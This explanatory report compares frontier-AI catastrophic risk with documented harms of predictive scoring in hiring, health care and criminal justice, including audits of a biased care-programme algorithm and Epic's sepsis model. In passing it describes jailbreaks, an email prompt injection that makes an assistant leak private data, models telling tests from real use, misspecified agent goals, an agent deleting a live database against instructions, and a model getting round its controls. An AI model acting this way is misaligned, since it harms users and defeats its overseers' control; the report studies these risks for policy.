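# Catastrophic risks from frontier AI models compared with the harms of predictive systems in hiring, health care and criminal justice

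## What is being compared, and how the comparison arose

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) are concerned with two different kinds of system. A narrow predictive system is a model or rule that turns data about a person into a score or category for one kind of decision, such as whether a job applicant gets an interview. A general-purpose model, also known as a foundation model, learns from broad data and can do many tasks; the chatbot ChatGPT runs on such models. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Predictive systems have already harmed people in hiring, health care and criminal justice. The fear about frontier models is that one could contribute to mass deaths or very large losses.

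*Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) is a background paper from the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee for a legislative hearing on both kinds of system. It contrasts the "concrete, common risks" of predictive systems with frontier risks that are "speculative and remote" for now but possibly catastrophic.

### Narrow predictive systems

In an invented example, a county court has records of 10,000 people whom judges released before trial. Each record lists the person's age, earlier missed hearings and any other pending charge, and whether the person went on to miss a hearing, as 2,000 did. A software company runs a fitting procedure that adjusts the weights of the first three facts until the predicted outcomes are as close as possible to the actual ones. The rounded weights form a points table in which one earlier missed hearing adds two points,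 two or more add four, a pending charge adds one, and being under 25 adds one. A new defendant aged 22, with one missed hearing and a pending charge, scores four.

The score has no effect until someone picks a cut-off. Suppose the court flags everybody with four points or more. The tool recommends detention for them, and a judge sees the recommendation and decides. In the old records, 2,000 people would have reached the cut-off, of whom 900 missed a hearing and 1,100 did not. Those 1,100 make up 55% of the flagged group and about 14% of the 8,000 people who never missed a hearing. That 14% is the false positive rate, the share of people without the predicted outcome whom the system flags. A cut-off of five would lower it, but the court would then fail to flag more of the people who miss hearings. The records can't show how many needless detentions are justified to prevent one missed hearing,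 so the court has to decide. Researchers also check whether a score is calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group.

An accurate score can still lead to a bad decision. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recounts how a hospital used data on 15,000 pneumonia patients to build a model to identify those at greatest risk. One of the most accurate candidate models recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients. Asthmatics in the data had died less often than other pneumonia patients because they automatically got extra care, asthma being such a serious complication. Acting on this correlation would have taken away the care that produced it. The hospital found the error in testing.

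Such tools can be built on small datasets. The Ohio Risk Assessment System, which scores criminal defendants, is based on data from 452 people from Ohio, and several other states have since adopted it.

In hiring, predictive systems help decide whom to reject at the résumé stage, whom to interview and how to rate an applicant's recorded video answers. In health care, they help decide which patients get a place in an extra-care programme, who can go home, whose readings set off a sepsis alarm, and whether an insurer keeps paying. Criminal courts use their scores for bail and sentencing. American state laws call such choices "consequential decisions".

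The developer is the company that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on or for other people. Both can cause harm. In the invented example, the developer chose the three inputs and the court, as deployer, chose the cut-off.

### General-purpose and frontier models

Developers train a general-purpose model on far more data, and not for any particular decision. The second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the stages. Developers first collect and filter text, images and other material from across the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, which is a set of connected numerical units, and adjust the strengths of the connections, or weights, to reduce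 its errors. A language model is usually trained to predict the next fragment of a text. The same principle produced the court's points table, but a model that predicts well across so much material ends up with usable patterns of grammar, fact and program code. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

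Developers then refine the model in post-training, using chosen examples and rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as a correct mathematical result. Next, they combine the model with other software to make a product. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content processing to the model GPT-5.

A model can work as an agent when it is connected to more software, which engineers call scaffolding. Suppose a court clerk asks an agent to remind everybody who has a hearing next week. The model outputs a command to open the court calendar, and the scaffolding carries it out and feeds the list of names back to the model. The model then outputs a search for telephone numbers, then the text of a message, then a command to send it. This loop runs until the task is finished or something breaks. Nobody approves the individual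 steps unless the deployer has built in such a check, so an error can send the message to the wrong people. The same model could do other work with other tools, and nothing prevents the clerk from typing in the facts about a defendant and asking it for a risk score.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Several laws use a FLOP threshold to define a frontier model. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the reasoning is that progress has come mostly from putting more resources into training, so the frontier models at any given time are generally those with the largest training runs. Training compute has become a somewhat weaker guide to which models are at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues found that from January 2025 onwards, gains came increasingly from post-training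 and from letting models compute for longer when they answer a question.

The set of frontier models also changes quickly. In January 2025 the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and AlphaFold-3, a predictor of molecular structures, as examples of the most advanced models. Four months later the California paper listed entirely different models: OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1.

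A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage. California's law on frontier models sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, but "catastrophic" describes only the severity; the probability could be one in ten or one in a million. Because the threshold applies to a single incident, a scoring system that wrongly turned away thousands of patients, one at a time over several years, could do comparable harm in total without meeting it.

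### The dispute around the Bletchley Park summit

American policymakers focused on predictive systems first. In October 2022 the White House published a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which dealt mainly with automated decision systems. The next month OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months. In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and chose frontier AI as its subject.

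The governments' joint text, the Bletchley Declaration, was broader than that choice suggests. In it, they stressed risks at the frontier, including misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity, but also recognised effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The dispute was mostly about emphasis. Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, defended the focus by saying that global discussions had produced no in-depth work "solely on the Frontier".

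A week later Oliver Marsh, in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks*, objected on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that tracks harmful automated decisions about welfare payments, credit, policing and education. He granted that governments should pay attention to national security risks, even speculative ones. But he argued that well-resourced organisations, many of them linked to leading technology companies, were already working on catastrophic risk, and that journalists already liked the topic. A government could have offset that power by giving its attention to people who had no means of challenging decisions about their lives. Donelan and Marsh were partly discussing different things, since she meant discussions between governments and he meant research groups, money and the press.

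To show the imbalance, Marsh compared the €113 million that technology companies had spent on lobbying the EU in one year with the roughly €2 million a year that one of the main philanthropic funds for civil-society work on AI spends on advocacy. The gap shows who can afford to be heard in Brussels. It is weaker evidence that frontier risk crowds out other subjects, because the €113 million covers all the companies' EU lobbying, which may well include lobbying against safety rules.

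At the summit, companies had agreed to give governments a role in testing models before release. Marsh thought such testing could also help regulators check high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act, which was still being negotiated, but he wanted the tests to cover labour conditions, data collection and environmental effects as well. He argued that the remedy for existing harms was closer adherence to human rights, which didn't require inventing anything new.

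US Vice President Kamala Harris made the best-known statement of the objection in a speech at the American embassy in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the summit. According to the White House transcript, she first described AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-formulated bioweapons that could endanger millions of lives, and said that these threats were "without question" profound. She then turned to harms already occurring. If a faulty algorithm throws an older man off his health-care plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She asked the same about the family of a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a democracy whose citizens can no longer tell fact from fiction.

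Harris wanted governments to address the "full spectrum" of AI risk, which is a case for covering more kinds of risk rather than replacing one with another. Consistent with that reading, she announced in the speech a US AI Safety Institute to set standards for testing models and described a national programme for reporting unsafe uses of AI in hospitals.

Harris's question shifts the meaning of "existential" from the survival of humanity to the ruin of one life. This is a fair point about severity, since the harm to the man without a health plan may be as severe as any other. But the question leaves out how many people suffer such a loss and how likely the larger disaster is, and Harris gave no figures for either.

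Her cases also show that the distinction between present and future harm does not match the distinction between predictive and general-purpose systems. The health-plan algorithm is plausibly a narrow predictive system. Facial recognition is also narrow, but it compares a face with stored images rather than predicting anything. Deepfakes and mass disinformation come from generative AI and were also doing harm in 2023. Marsh's examples are just as mixed. They include automated welfare decisions and Kenyan workers who earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling disturbing material for ChatGPT. A government that addressed only present harms would still have many problems with general-purpose models to address.

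### The scope of the International AI Safety Reports

The countries at Bletchley Park also agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report's two full editions differ in scope.

Bengio excluded narrow AI from the scope of the 2025 edition, which was the work of 96 experts. He explained that general-purpose AI had advanced fastest, that researchers had studied and understood its risks less, and that other forums already dealt with narrow systems. He added that narrow AI can also pose significant risks, such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical treatment recommendations, so the exclusion does not imply that its harms were small.

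Bias nevertheless had a full section in 2025, alongside reliability and loss of control, because general-purpose models show it too. Training data underrepresent some groups and contain old prejudices about others; a model trained on hiring data that reflect past favouritism learns to repeat it. Some of the section's evidence came from systems that the scope excluded: facial recognition, predictions of reoffending, and health-care tools that underestimated the needs of patients from marginalised racial and ethnic groups. The results for general-purpose models were less settled. When researchers tested models on screening CVs and writing news, the models often favoured White women's names over Black women's, but in some cases Hispanic or Black men fared worst. Bengio called the evidence on such combined racial and gender bias early and inconclusive.

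Bengio and colleagues narrowed the February 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that the previous edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Their reasons for the change were that careful analysis helps most where uncertainty is greatest, and that the report should complement other assessments, including that of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The strength of the second reason depends on how good those other assessments turn out to be.

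The "emerging" risks in the 2026 edition include biological weapons and loss of control, but also less than catastrophic harms, some of which are already happening, such as scams, sexual images made without consent, unreliable medical advice and the loss of entry-level jobs. Bengio and colleagues described the evidence as robust for some risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, but as consisting of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis for others.

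The 2026 edition has no section or glossary entry on bias. It mentions bias only in passing, in the chapter on reliability, where a table of failures lists inaccurate and biased medical information and the text names wrongful denial of care as a possible consequence of bad answers. Hiring scores and bail scores were outside the scope of both editions. But the 2026 edition dropped the earlier edition's sustained discussion of bias in general-purpose models, which employers and hospitals can use for decisions that predictive systems also inform.

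## The argument that frontier models pose a different kind of risk

Two overlapping groups of researchers gave the argument its standard form in 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed testing general-purpose models for dangerous abilities. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed safety standards, reports to regulators and possibly licences. Several contributors worked at AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which were building such models. The legal scholar Noam Kolt made a similar case at greater length in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024), but he had contributed to both earlier papers, so his article does not independently confirm them.

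All three conclude that laws regulating AI by area of use, such as hiring or policing, will miss part of the danger. That conclusion depends on several premises, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Capabilities that nobody sought

A developer who trains a language model to predict text does not choose each of its abilities. Kolt gives the example of GPT-3, which learned to write computer code although OpenAI had trained it to produce English text. Shevlane and colleagues feared that models could become skilled at deception, cyberattacks or weapons design in the same way, without anyone intending it.

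Anderljung and colleagues add that such skills can appear abruptly. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but its success at a particular task may stay near zero and then rise steeply. They give modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, and acknowledge that other researchers dispute the pattern. Part of the jump can come from the scoring, because a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers can make steady improvement look sudden. If the answers have five digits, a model that gets each digit right half the time will pass about 3% of the questions, while one that gets each digit right nine times in ten will pass 59%.

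The argument depends only on developers sometimes missing an ability before release, whether or not abilities appear suddenly. Nobody can test a model on every task it might perform, and users keep finding abilities after release. For instance, they discovered that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers.

The court's points table in the earlier example can only produce a whole number from zero to six. More data might make the number more accurate, but would never enable the table to write code. The table can still fail in ways nobody expected, as the pneumonia model did with asthmatics. But such a failure is a wrong answer to a known question, and the court can look for it by comparing scores with outcomes for each group.

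Later evidence supports part of this premise. In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is weaker than evidence that the models would provide such help. Bengio and colleagues also found that models had more often begun to distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Shevlane and colleagues had listed this skill as dangerous in 2023. However, twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of more capable models, so developers now look for some of these abilities on purpose and are less likely to be surprised by them.

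### Open-ended use

An employer buys a hiring score for a stated purpose and can describe the likely applicants in advance. It also knows that the two mistakes that matter are rejecting someone who would have done the job well and interviewing someone who would not have. Regulators can therefore decide beforehand whom to inspect and what to measure. According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), regulators spent years before ChatGPT applying existing rules to predictive systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits, and policymakers designed their regulatory tools around the features of such systems.

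A general-purpose model has no such list of uses. Developers release it through chatbots and programming interfaces open to every sector. Shevlane and colleagues objected to the draft EU AI Act's focus on "high-risk" applications, arguing that a sufficiently dangerous model could pose risks even in a domain that looks harmless. Anderljung and colleagues considered sector-specific rules valuable but incomplete for the same reason. Rules for hospitals and courts, for example, would not cover a person who used an ordinary chatbot to plan an attack.

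Real predictive systems do not fit this contrast neatly. The Ohio risk tool, for example, had a known purpose, but that did not guarantee it would be used on a known population once other states adopted it.

Kolt also argues that, because general-purpose models have open-ended uses, a flaw in one passes into the products that other companies build on it. He compares this to a 2017 breach in which a single vulnerability in a widely used software framework exposed the financial records of 143 million consumers. A flaw in a popular hiring product can also affect many employers, but only in hiring, whereas a flaw in a general-purpose model could affect medicine, banking and software at once. The potential reach of such a flaw has grown since Kolt wrote. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

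### Hostile users

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but users find ways around the refusals. Anderljung and colleagues describe two methods. In a "jailbreak", a user finds wording that gets the model to do what its developer meant to prevent. In a "prompt injection", an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will process. For example, an email that looks harmless to its recipient can contain text that directs an AI email assistant to send out the recipient's private data.

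Measures that block harmful uses of a model, such as stricter refusals, tend to block good uses too, because the same request can be innocent or harmful. A company's marketing text and a propagandist's may be hard to tell apart, and the developer can't see the circumstances that distinguish them.

People also try to manipulate predictive systems. An applicant can fill a CV with keywords that raise its hiring score, but this can get them at most an undeserved interview. Even an attacker who took over the system could do little with the scores beyond causing bad hiring decisions.

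There is now good evidence that criminals and states misuse general-purpose AI. Bengio and colleagues cite companies' security analyses reporting that state-associated groups used AI tools in cyber operations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, describes campaigns the FBI has recorded since April 2025 in which attackers used AI-generated voices to impersonate senior American officials.

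Such cases show that users can redirect the technology, but not that it makes mass killing easier. Shevlane and colleagues point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause extreme harm often fail, because it is difficult. A model would add to the danger only if it helped with the steps at which such groups fail, and voice fraud is no evidence of that. In computer security, a model that finds vulnerabilities can help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them, and Anderljung and colleagues leave open which side would gain more.

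### Action through tools

Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities depend on her tools. Better tools can extend what a model does even when the model stays the same. This matters most for agents, which can use those tools unsupervised.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) treats agents as the main source of catastrophic danger and describes two ways they can go wrong without a hostile user. First, the developer may specify the goal badly. Kolt gives the example of an AI whose goal is to reduce energy use at water-treatment plants, and which cuts off their power to achieve it. Second, even if the developer specifies the goal well, the model may learn a different one that produces the right behaviour in training and tests but not in real use. Tests that resemble the training will not reveal this second problem.

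Bengio, Cohen and colleagues suggest making agents safer by limiting a system's knowledge to one domain, restricting the actions it can take and shortening the period over which it can plan. A bail score already meets all three conditions. It contains a few weights, outputs a number and makes no plans, and a judge makes the decision. Agents are not the only systems that can act unsupervised, since some hiring software could reject applicants without human review, but rejection is the only action that software can take.

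Events since 2023 have strengthened this premise more than the others. In July 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also cite disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 that their models had affected real systems outside the companies' test environments. In OpenAI's case a model got round its controls, while in Anthropic's people had misconfigured the test environments. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh still judge agents too unreliable for complex real-world tasks. This unreliability makes a deliberate attack harder to complete but accidents more likely.

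### Copies

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. In February 2023, Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. Anderljung and colleagues cite this leak among several examples of how quickly capabilities spread. In March, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 trying to recreate ChatGPT by training LLaMA further on sample answers from an OpenAI model. An open version of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took longer, appearing about two years after the original.

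Anderljung and colleagues warn that these examples may not be typical and that some were harmless or beneficial. They also note that running a frontier model usually takes advanced hardware, which slows its spread. The rising cost of training slows it too, since fewer groups can now afford to reproduce a leading model from scratch. Neither obstacle helps much once the weights are public, because anyone can rent hardware to run the files, which nobody can recall. Governments have done little about this so far. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI.

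The bail table would fit on an index card, and anyone could copy it. But having a copy wouldn't let them detain anyone, because the harm comes from the court's power over defendants. If the court stops using a bad score, that score no longer harms new defendants.

### How quickly capabilities take effect

The premises so far concern what models can do and who can use them, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue is a poor guide to what will happen. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in control. They argue that new methods, the products people build with them, and the adoption of those products advance at different speeds.

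Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence comes from about 50 uses of machine learning they collected, in which systems predicted people's behaviour or outcomes, including criminal risk and child maltreatment, to make decisions about them. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of the delay in adopting newer techniques to safety, since complex models are hard to test. A sepsis detection tool from the company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals. This example supports their point about caution, but it also weakens the claim that developers can specify a predictive system's errors beforehand.

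Narayanan and Kapoor found slow adoption outside such sensitive fields as well. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Electric power didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after the first central generating station. A 2026 McKinsey survey, cited by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, found that nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use somewhere in their organisation. The survey shows how widely organisations use AI but not how heavily, so it doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor.

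If change is this slow, institutions can find problems while they are small and respond to them. For example, after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators added circuit breakers that pause trading. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience, meaning better defences and recovery, to drastic controls on models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for accidents in hospitals, courts and other cautious organisations. It is less reassuring about attackers, who do not need to get a regulator's approval or reorganise a factory. Anderljung and colleagues had made the related point that criminals, terrorists and hostile states are harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical sectors. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic also fit poorly with Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that risks will arise mainly from deployment, because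 these models affected outside systems during testing.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, criticized the essay more broadly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It rejected the claims that advanced AI would spread slowly and that people could rely on controlling it without also aligning its goals with theirs. That disagreement is largely about systems more capable than today's, so present evidence can't settle it.

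The two sides also address different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they regard as the median outcome, without attaching probabilities to it. The case for regulating frontier models concerns outcomes much worse than the median. A forecaster could be right that AI will most likely resemble electricity and still think it has a one in a hundred chance of causing a disaster. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar objection. It says Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but that this is the wrong question, and it names biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk.

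### The size of the worst outcome

Shevlane and colleagues call a risk extreme if the harm would be very large even relative to how widely people use the model. They suggest a threshold of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption to society and politics. This is far above the threshold in California's law.

The harm from a flawed hiring score grows roughly in proportion to its use. An employer that applies it to ten times as many applicants will wrongly reject roughly ten times as many people, so a sample of ordinary decisions gives a fair idea of the total harm. With a frontier model, a single conversation might help somebody release a pathogen, and a hundred million harmless conversations provide little information about that risk. Specialised biological tools could also be dangerous, so the size of the worst outcome depends on more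 than a model's generality. Anderljung and colleagues left such tools to more targeted laws.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the usual view that an existential catastrophe, which would wipe out humanity or permanently curtail its potential, must be a single decisive event. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes this view and excludes a combination of events that is "bad in sum" from his definition. Kasirzadeh proposes a second type, which she calls accumulative. Smaller harms, usually discussed as ethical or social risks, build up until they pass a critical threshold.

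Her distinction exposes a choice about which risks the standard argument counts. Shevlane and colleagues left out "structural" risks, which depend especially on how AI interacts with society, because tests of a model reveal little about them. They also left out harm from models that perform important tasks incompetently. Both exclusions make sense for designing tests, but they leave out much of the harm that predictive systems cause. Kolt, by contrast, includes the gradual erosion of democratic institutions. One of his examples is the recommendation algorithm, a narrow system that chooses which videos or posts people see.

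Biased scores can lead to many wrongful rejections and detentions, which can add up to an enormous injustice without pushing society past a point of no return. To show that they would, one would have to identify that point and explain how the harms reinforce one another, which is at least as hard to demonstrate as a sudden catastrophe. But the simpler objection to California's single-incident threshold does not depend on showing this.

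### Expected loss

One way to compare a certain harm with an unlikely disaster is to multiply the cost of each by its probability. The numbers in this example are invented. A hiring score used across a country causes $200 million in losses every year, mostly wages that wrongly rejected applicants would have earned. A frontier model might cause a disaster costing $500 billion. The hiring loss is certain, so its expected cost is $200 million a year. The disaster's expected cost per year is $500 billion multiplied by the chance that it happens in a given year.

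| Assumed yearly chance of the disaster | Expected yearly loss from the disaster | Compared with the hiring score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | 25 times as large |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | 2.5 times as large |
| 1 in 2,500 | $200 million | Equal |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | A quarter as large |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | One fortieth as large |

The ranking changes at a probability of 1 in 2,500, which is $200 million divided by $500 billion. If two people agree on every other fact, the one who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 should regard the frontier model as the larger problem, and the one who thinks it is 1 in 10,000 should regard the hiring score as the larger problem.

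They can't settle this disagreement from past experience. The court in the earlier example could estimate its false positive rate from 10,000 records, but no frontier model has yet caused a disaster of this size, and a record of zero disasters is consistent with every row of the table. Five years would pass without a disaster 99.5% of the time if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000, and 99.95% of the time if it were 1 in 10,000. To rule out a yearly chance above 1 in 2,500 with 95% confidence, an observer would need about 7,500 years without a disaster. The risk would also have to be comparable across those years, but developers replace their leading models within months.

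Narayanan and Kapoor make this a central objection. According to a summary by the Austin ML Journal Club (2025), they contrast estimates of AI risk with the actuarial data behind insurance prices, and conclude that the estimates are a poor basis for policy. Surveys don't supply such data, because they record what researchers believe. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36% of the AI researchers who responded thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The objection also applies to people who dismiss the risk as negligible, because they too are choosing a row of the table without data.

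A government that knew the probability of a disaster would still need to compare how much each way of spending its money would reduce expected losses. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that $10 million would pay either for audits that halve the hiring loss or for tests that cut the chance of the disaster by a tenth. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the disaster has the larger expected loss, but the audits save $100 million a year and the tests only $50 million. The government should start with the audits, though the tests would still be worth buying. This calculation ignores who suffers, because it counts a loss that falls repeatedly on one disadvantaged group the same as an equal loss spread over everybody.

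Kolt suggests a different rule, the maximin principle, for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities, a condition economists call Knightian uncertainty. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines the principle as choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In the example, it favours preventing the $500 billion disaster whether the chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. This disregard for probability is also a weakness, because any disaster someone can imagine would outrank any harm already happening. Sunstein considers the principle a bad general guide to policy and reserves it for special situations.

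Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the precautionary principle, which calls for caution when a harm would be severe and its likelihood is unknown. Kolt is wary of that principle because strict limits could deprive society of valuable medical or scientific uses of AI and could even slow work on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that drastic controls could make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. A government that plans for worst cases therefore also has to consider how much harm its own rules could do.

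### The charge of speculation and the evidence dilemma

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), answering a critic who accepted their economic picture but thought that AI's emergent capabilities made it fundamentally different from earlier technologies and justified restrictions on what companies release. They object that such measures "restrict activity based on anticipated harms rather than realized or demonstrated ones", a passage Stephen Downes quotes on his website while disagreeing with the argument. They also object that the restrictions fall on people not directly responsible for the harm and bypass normal processes of government.

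The charge fairly describes how the category began. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as those that could have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and wrote in 2023 that the models then in use did not appear to have them. Shevlane and colleagues also propose a conditional test, which would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. This test can show that a disaster is possible, but not how likely it is. In 2026, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh still found that the evidence for catastrophic risk came mainly from capability evaluations and expert judgement, and that the likelihood of catastrophe was uncertain.

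But some of the premises are less speculative than others. People have copied models against their developers' wishes, criminals have misused AI, and AI agents have damaged real systems. Nobody has observed such events leading to mass death or comparable loss. Governments regulate some dangers before a disaster, and Kolt points to the licensing of nuclear materials and the safety rules for laboratories that handle pathogens. However, regulators in those fields know more about how the harm would occur, so the comparison supports acting early more strongly than it supports any particular rule for AI.

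Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Kolt finds an older version of this problem in the work of David Collingridge, who observed that a technology is easiest to change before anyone can foresee its consequences and hard to change once they are clear.

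The dilemma is less severe for predictive systems. A rejected applicant or a detained defendant suffers a loss that compensation may not repair, but each case also produces evidence that can protect later applicants and defendants. For a catastrophe, the first conclusive case would be the event that the rules were meant to prevent. Acting too early is also dangerous. According to a review in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work, a main lesson of Narayanan and Kapoor's writing is that safety laws passed now would have the wrong targets.

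Both sides want governments to know more. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. Anderljung and colleagues ask for registration and reporting by developers, and Kolt asks for disclosure rules and protection for whistleblowers. The two sides disagree about whether a government should be able to block a model's release before anyone has shown that the model causes harm.

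## Audits of predictive systems in use

Predictive systems leave records that outsiders can check. Each score has a date, and hospital or court files often show what happened to the person afterwards. In a retrospective audit, researchers link old scores to these outcomes and count the mistakes, both overall and for each group. The main obstacle is access, because developers usually keep their algorithms and data secret. The best-known audits come from researchers who were given a hospital's files, a university that tested software used in its own wards, and journalists who obtained a Florida county's records.

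### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial scores to choose among patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited one of the most widely used scores at a large academic hospital. The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

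The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure among Black patients at any given score.

The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its developer had built it to predict how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, and it did this well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including distrust of the health system, doctors' perceptions of Black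 patients, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a clinic. Cost was the wrong target because less money was spent on Black patients who were equally ill, so an accurate forecast of it underestimated their illness.

To estimate the effect on places in the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but no real score could match it, because the simulation sorted patients by illnesses that doctors recorded after the algorithm had made its prediction.

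In a second experiment, which better shows what a developer could achieve, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data and changed only the target. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted chronic conditions. The model that predicted chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, as its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

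Doctors made the final decision on many of the places, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same bias. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the two teams tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build such improvements into a later version of the product. The 84% reduction comes from an experiment on past data and does not show how many hospitals later used a corrected score.

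### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic records software to hospitals, released a model that rates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Staff get an alert when the rating passes a cut-off the hospital chooses.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, the two thirds that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Only about 12% of the alerts were correct. Alerts are most useful when doctors have not yet acted, but the model flagged only 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics.

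Researchers often summarise a model's performance as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. The Michigan researchers calculated an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

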